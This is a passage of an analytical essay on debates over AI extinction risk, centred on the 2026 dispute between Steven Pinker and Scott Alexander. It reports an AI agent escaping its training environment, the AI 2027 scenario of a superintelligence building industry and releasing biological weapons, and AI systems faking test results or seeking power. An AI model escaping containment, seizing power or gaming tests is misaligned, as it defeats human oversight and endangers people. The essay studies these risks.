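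Constantin reports no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that announced the plan, Altman and Brockman start from a "core belief" that AI should increase people's power and leave them in control. They give this belief as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They would rather give up superintelligence altogether than build it and have people lose control of the future. They rank these two outcomes without estimating how likely either is, so a reader who puts the danger at 1 percent could agree with them as easily as Yudkowsky could.

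The plan therefore needs only the modest claim as a principle, but it would need more as a policy, because slowing down puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI reports that it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". How much disadvantage is worth accepting depends on how much danger a given limit would remove, and Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. A company could accept both principles and propose a first limit so high that it never had to stop.

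## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, 2026

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, doubted stories of AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and calls most of them preposterous. He is blunter than Narayanan and Kapoor, who never quite said that the risk of extinction is very low. In September 2026, his dismissal of these stories led to a public quarrel with Scott Alexander, whose 2014 essay had popularised the motte-and-bailey charge. Alexander thought Pinker mocked people who worry about AI and then presented himself as only offering arguments. Pinker thought Alexander had taken criticism of an idea as an insult.

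Alexander calls Pinker's public writing "dishonorable" and complains that Pinker does one thing and defends another. Neither man uses the term motte-and-bailey in his complaint, but Alexander's is close enough to that charge to put to the four-part test. Pinker separates AI safety from AI doom, much as critics of AI warnings separate the modest claim from the strong one.

### The challenge

The quarrel began during a run of alarming news. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traces it to the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Twelve days later, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. Alexander offered to debate Pinker anywhere, at any time.

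In another post that day, Alexander complained that Pinker's main contributions had been to say, "or to boost other people saying", that people fear AI only because they are male, that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles", that they are paranoid, and that they deserve to be laughed out of the room.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, comparing himself to a duellist who fires into the ground. He argued that formal debates force a complicated question into two sides and reward clever put-downs. He thought bets should be about predictions that somebody can check, not about which speaker wins over an audience. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but he stood by the word "preposterous" and wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

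That distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Alexander had objected to what Pinker said about "us". Pinker replied that he had "never criticised or publicly disagreed with you", let alone called him names. Someone can insult a group without mentioning any particular member, so Pinker's denial could be true and Alexander's complaint still justified.

Pinker had criticised the group. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him saying that discussions of the threat from AI had lost touch with psychology, the history of technology and every other source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". He added that the people in these discussions share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit is to start with a couple of assumptions and pile further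 doubtful ones on top. Criticising how people reason falls somewhere between attacking an idea and attacking a person, and it is legitimate if Pinker can say which assumptions are doubtful. But Alexander belongs to the rationalist community and could reasonably have felt included.

### What Alexander defends

Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one so that he could read Pinker's words aloud to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. He then addressed four arguments from Pinker's letter.

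The first was about intelligence. Pinker thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and ends in "perfect omniscience". He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander answered with a deliberately simple argument that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will be more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just short of human ability. He also argues that mental abilities tend to go together. Psychologists have found this in rats and across species of primates, and he says the AI systems that translate best also write the best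 sonnets and forecast politics best.

Pinker's mention of omniscience makes the other side's position seem easier to attack than it is. MIRI accepts that a superintelligence would need to run experiments, which would slow it down. The usual definition of superintelligence requires only that a system greatly outperform people, which it can do without knowing everything. Uneven abilities are also less reassuring than Pinker suggests, since a system that was hopeless at comedy might still be extremely good at breaking into computers.

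Alexander's answer has limits too. Having no reason to expect progress to stop at a given point isn't itself a reason to expect it to continue, so he is relying on the trend. The trend is strong evidence that AI will surpass people, but it provides little evidence about what such a system would try to do or whether people could stop it. If someone had asked Alexander why extinction was likely and he had said only that GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6, he would have been defending a bold claim with a modest one. But he was answering an objection about intelligence, and his reply addresses it.

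Alexander also used Pinker's past predictions against him. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander says that he expected larger models to overcome such failures and that Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could count the trophies. In 2023 Pinker pointed to another simple failure of reasoning and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

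Alexander thinks the record shows that at every stage Pinker found it "implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it was already". The 2023 remark doesn't show that, because Pinker was doubting that AI would improve exponentially, and a technology can improve steadily without doing so. Pinker was wrong about exponential improvement on at least one well-known measure, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. That length has kept doubling at regular or shrinking intervals, so its growth has been exponential or faster. But this was a smaller mistake than the one Alexander attributes to him.

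### How likely Alexander thinks extinction is

Robbins (2026) gives Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone as 25 to 30 percent in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in which the novelist Ayn Rand referees the dispute. Pinker, citing two of Alexander's other posts, puts the estimate between one in five and one in three. These figures are alarming, but all are below an even chance.

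So Alexander doesn't seem to hold the strong claim. He could still hold it if he thought people might well never build superintelligence. For instance, if he put the overall chance of extinction at 30 percent and the chance that anyone builds superintelligence at 50 percent, his chance of extinction given superintelligence would be 60 percent (0.30 divided by 0.50). But he expects AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, so his estimate given superintelligence is probably not much higher than his overall one. Refuting Yudkowsky's 90 percent estimate therefore doesn't refute Alexander's position.

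In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers commentators who think AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products or to get rules that shut out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

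Alexander uses the survey to show that people outside the companies are worried, and it is good evidence of that. It would be much weaker evidence for his own figure, because the question combined extinction with disempowerment, and a researcher who answered 10 percent would have counted towards the majority while disagreeing with him substantially.

### Safety and doom

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long Quillette essay with a subtitle about "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". The title comes from Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war, and the first heading comes from Alexander's "Really?" The table summarizes both men's positions, based partly on their own words and partly on Robbins's account of the dispute.

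| Question | Pinker | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI dangerous? | Yes | Yes |
| What should governments do? | Regulate it, with liability and payment for harm among the safeguards | Regulate it, with limits on computing power |
| Will AI surpass human intelligence? | Intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems | Yes, at some point |
| Does AI's need for people protect them? | Yes, because people make its chips and electricity | No, because people will hand over control |
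| What are the odds of extinction? | Such figures are "moods with decimal points" | 25–30% |

The first two rows list what Pinker accepts as safety, which is a lot. Robbins notes that Pinker and Alexander also agree that governments shouldn't ban AI. The other rows list Pinker's reasons for rejecting doom, which vary in strength.

Richards and colleagues had already made the argument about chips and electricity in Montreal. Alexander answered it in 2023, and *AI 2027*, the forecast he later co-wrote, includes the answer in its story. In the ending that Pinker quotes, a superintelligent system first "expands around humans, tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". It releases its biological weapons only in mid-2030, when it has an industry of its own. AI's need for people protects them only while it lasts. Pinker therefore has to show that it would last, or that people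 would notice it ending and act, and the fact that today's data centres need human electricians doesn't show either.

Pinker's phrase about moods expresses the same doubt about forecasts as Narayanan and Kapoor's, and it is a fair objection to anyone who treats 25 percent as a measurement. But "preposterous" is also a judgement about probability, even without a figure. Pinker would be sliding from "unknowable" to "very low" if he had no other arguments. He does have others, about intelligence and dependence, but his conclusion depends on whether they hold.

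Pinker also doubts that greater intelligence brings a desire for power, a question Shermer (2026) raises when introducing an interview with him in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. Pinker may well be right, since clever people aren't always ambitious and nobody has to build ambition into a machine. But MIRI's argument doesn't depend on such a desire, because MIRI sees power as a means to almost any goal. To answer this, Pinker would need to argue that AI systems won't pursue goals persistently enough to seek power, or that developers can reliably limit what the systems do to achieve their goals.

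### A story and a probability

*AI 2027* is a better target than the one Pinker chose in September, when he used the paperclip maximiser as his example of a preposterous scenario. In that thought experiment, an AI is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material. Few people who fear AI expect this to happen literally. Alexander put his name to *AI 2027*, so Pinker can reasonably ask him to defend it.

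Pinker then describes the story's ending, in which drones finish off survivors in bunkers and submarines, and says that this is "not just a thought experiment", because Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Those odds cover every way AI might wipe out humanity, so the chance of this particular sequence of events, with these weapons in this year, must be far lower. Finding the drones absurd is therefore not enough reason to reject Alexander's overall estimate.

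Pinker also says that 2027 was the authors' "modal (most likely) year" and was about six weeks away. But the passage he had just quoted puts the killing in 2030, so 2027 can't be the date of the extinction. He does add, fairly, that the authors' median dates were "somewhat longer".

The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which there is an even chance. The gap between them can be large and is easy to miss. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 percent chance of happening before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2029, and she sees only a 25 percent chance of the event happening by the end of 2027. Someone who saw only a title containing 2027 would probably think her much more confident than that. The critics' complaint would apply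 to an advocate who used the title to alarm an audience, pointed to the median when someone objected, and then went back to the title, but Pinker doesn't accuse Alexander of this.

### One case or two

Alexander treats safety and doom as parts of one argument, and safety research matters to him mainly because it might prevent extinction. Robbins reports that he sees two possible futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one in which people permanently ban minds smarter than their own. This is consistent with opposing a ban now, since he would presumably want one only if the research failed. Pinker, by contrast, treats safety as ordinary caution with a dangerous technology, which people can practise without believing in extinction.

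Pinker is right that AI safety problems can be separated from the risk of extinction. A company should pay for the harm its products do, whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence. But some problems involve both. Alexander believes, according to Robbins, that a machine can have goals its builders didn't intend. This fault may lead a weak system to fake a test result, but it might be fatal in a system that could overpower people. Pinker can't dismiss the fatal case by classing the faked result as a safety problem, though Alexander can't treat every faked result as a step towards extinction either. They disagree about whether a system with this fault could become powerful enough to overpower people before anyone corrected the fault.

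The two labels also leave out people who hold an intermediate view. In March 2018, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* defended a "careful and tempered case" for worrying about AI, which recognised both the technology's promise and the small probability of disaster. Pinker had argued that worrying about remote dangers uses up resources, and that many past predictions had been wrong. The article accepted that resources are limited but replied that spending money on AI risk is wasteful only if the risk isn't serious, which is the point in dispute. It added that past mistakes don't justify dismissing every such worry.

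Someone with this view expects AI to go well and still wants a few people working to prevent extinction. Like Bentham's Bulldog, she is arguing about extinction, so "safety" in Pinker's sense doesn't quite describe her concern, but "doom" is plainly the wrong word for a small probability. If Pinker counts her among the doomers, he can't answer her just by showing that 25 percent is too high.

### The test applied to both men

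Pinker's claims about AI pass the test easily. He said most doom scenarios were preposterous, and said it again when Alexander challenged him. He agrees that AI is dangerous, but he doesn't offer this as a reason for thinking extinction is far-fetched. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he keeps to his bolder claim, the bailey, and tries to defend it.

Pinker's conduct is harder to judge. According to Alexander, Pinker tells the public that people fear AI because they are male or odd, and when someone objects, he points to his arguments about the nature of intelligence. If he then went back to spreading the jokes, the arguments would make them seem more respectable than they are. A reader who had laughed at the worriers might think a Harvard psychologist had shown that they deserved it, even though arguments about intelligence are not evidence about anyone's sex or private life.

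The first condition requires the motte and the bailey to come from the same speaker. Alexander's September list doesn't separate what Pinker said from what he shared, and it mostly paraphrases. People share posts because they agree with them, or because they find them funny or worth arguing about, so sharing a post is weaker evidence than writing one. Alexander wishes to read Pinker's own words back to him, which is the right method because it would require quoting sentences Pinker wrote.

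Pinker comes closest to a retreat in his response about name-calling, where both of his answers are narrower than the accusation. Alexander had accused him of insulting a group, but Pinker defended himself against the easier charge of insulting Alexander. He also described argument as his "principal contribution", which could be true of someone who mostly argued and occasionally jeered.

The last condition requires Pinker to have gone back to attacking people. According to Robbins, his November essay calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". This somewhat weakens his distinction between ideas and persons. A sensible person can hold a preposterous idea, but it is hard to call a concern depraved without implying something about whoever feels it. Still, this attack differs from saying that men fear AI because they are men, and it concerns a different question. On this evidence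 the charge against Pinker is unproved. If Alexander is right about the posts, Pinker was unfair to people he disagreed with, and that would be a fault even if he never used his arguments to deflect criticism of it.

Alexander does better on his own claims because he gives a probability, and it falls short of the strong claim. He is also open about his motives and admitted that he wanted to watch Pinker squirm. But he exaggerates Pinker's position. He presented a doubt about exponential improvement as a doubt about any improvement, and he ended his list of grievances with "every other dirty attack he can think of", which nobody could show to be true. Harris warned about this kind of exaggeration, which is different from retreating from one's own position.

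### Direction, speed and scale

The day before Pinker's essay appeared, the philosopher Dan Williams suggested another way to divide the question. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, starts from three predictions that are common among people who work on AI and its safety:

1. Within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
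2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

Each prediction combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. Williams leans towards the sceptics on speed and scale. He says extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and these are predictions of the largest and fastest change in human history. But he thinks the sceptics' arguments, the best of which don't dispute the direction, show at most that progress will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the effects more gradual.

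He also thinks the believers have the better record of predicting what AI can do. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025. By contrast, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the next five years has held up well. This is a good reason to take the same people seriously about capabilities, but a weaker reason to trust them about extinction, on which nobody has a record.

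Williams's division helps for the same reason as Yudkowsky's 2007 list of core and strong claims. If a sceptic says she accepts the direction but doubts the speed, nobody can honestly report that she expects superintelligence by 2030, and the believer knows that he still has to argue for the speed.

But the direction can itself become a motte. Suppose a forecaster announces that superintelligence will arrive by 2028 and persuades people to change their careers. In 2032 it still hasn't arrived, and when someone complains, he says he was directionally correct, since AI has kept improving. Then he announces a new date with the same confidence. He has defended the date, which people acted on, by retreating to the safer claim that AI would improve.

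The two halves can be very far apart. Williams reports that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Length here means how long the tasks take skilled people. At the slower rate, it grows about 11-fold in two years. At one doubling every three and a half months, it grows about 116-fold. Both forecasts point in the same direction, but a government would need to prepare for them quite differently.

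Removing the scale also leaves some of the predictions with little content. The second prediction is that AI will be far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Without "far better" and "nearly everything", all that remains is that AI will become more capable, which hardly anyone denies. A sceptic who accepts the direction should therefore say how much she accepts. She might mean that AI will eventually exceed people in most kinds of intellectual work, which is a substantial concession, or only that next year's models will be better than this year's.

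None of the three predictions includes extinction. Someone could accept all of them, dates included, and expect a century of medical progress in a decade, or reject the dates and fear that people will lose control gradually, over 50 years. Speed does affect the danger, but even if Pinker and Alexander agreed about it, they would still disagree about what a superintelligence would do.

Williams adds that the sceptics have no knockdown argument, so they must allow that the believers might be right, and that this should "weigh heavily on collective decision making". The sceptics do have to allow that possibility, but how heavily it should weigh depends on how probable it is and on the decision. Someone with no knockdown argument against a prediction could still give it a 1 percent or a 40 percent chance.

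Williams names Pinker among the responsible sceptics, who, as he uses the term, don't deny that AI can do things it is clearly on track to do. Pinker's guess about the trophies doesn't fit that description well, if Alexander reports it correctly. Pinker's view that intelligence is uneven and limited by the need for experiments fits much better, because it is a doubt about scale. "Preposterous" is harder to fit, since someone who calls a prediction preposterous isn't really allowing that it might come true. Pinker could reply that he calls extinction preposterous, while Williams is writing about superintelligence. He could then accept that superintelligence might arrive soon but deny that it would kill anyone.
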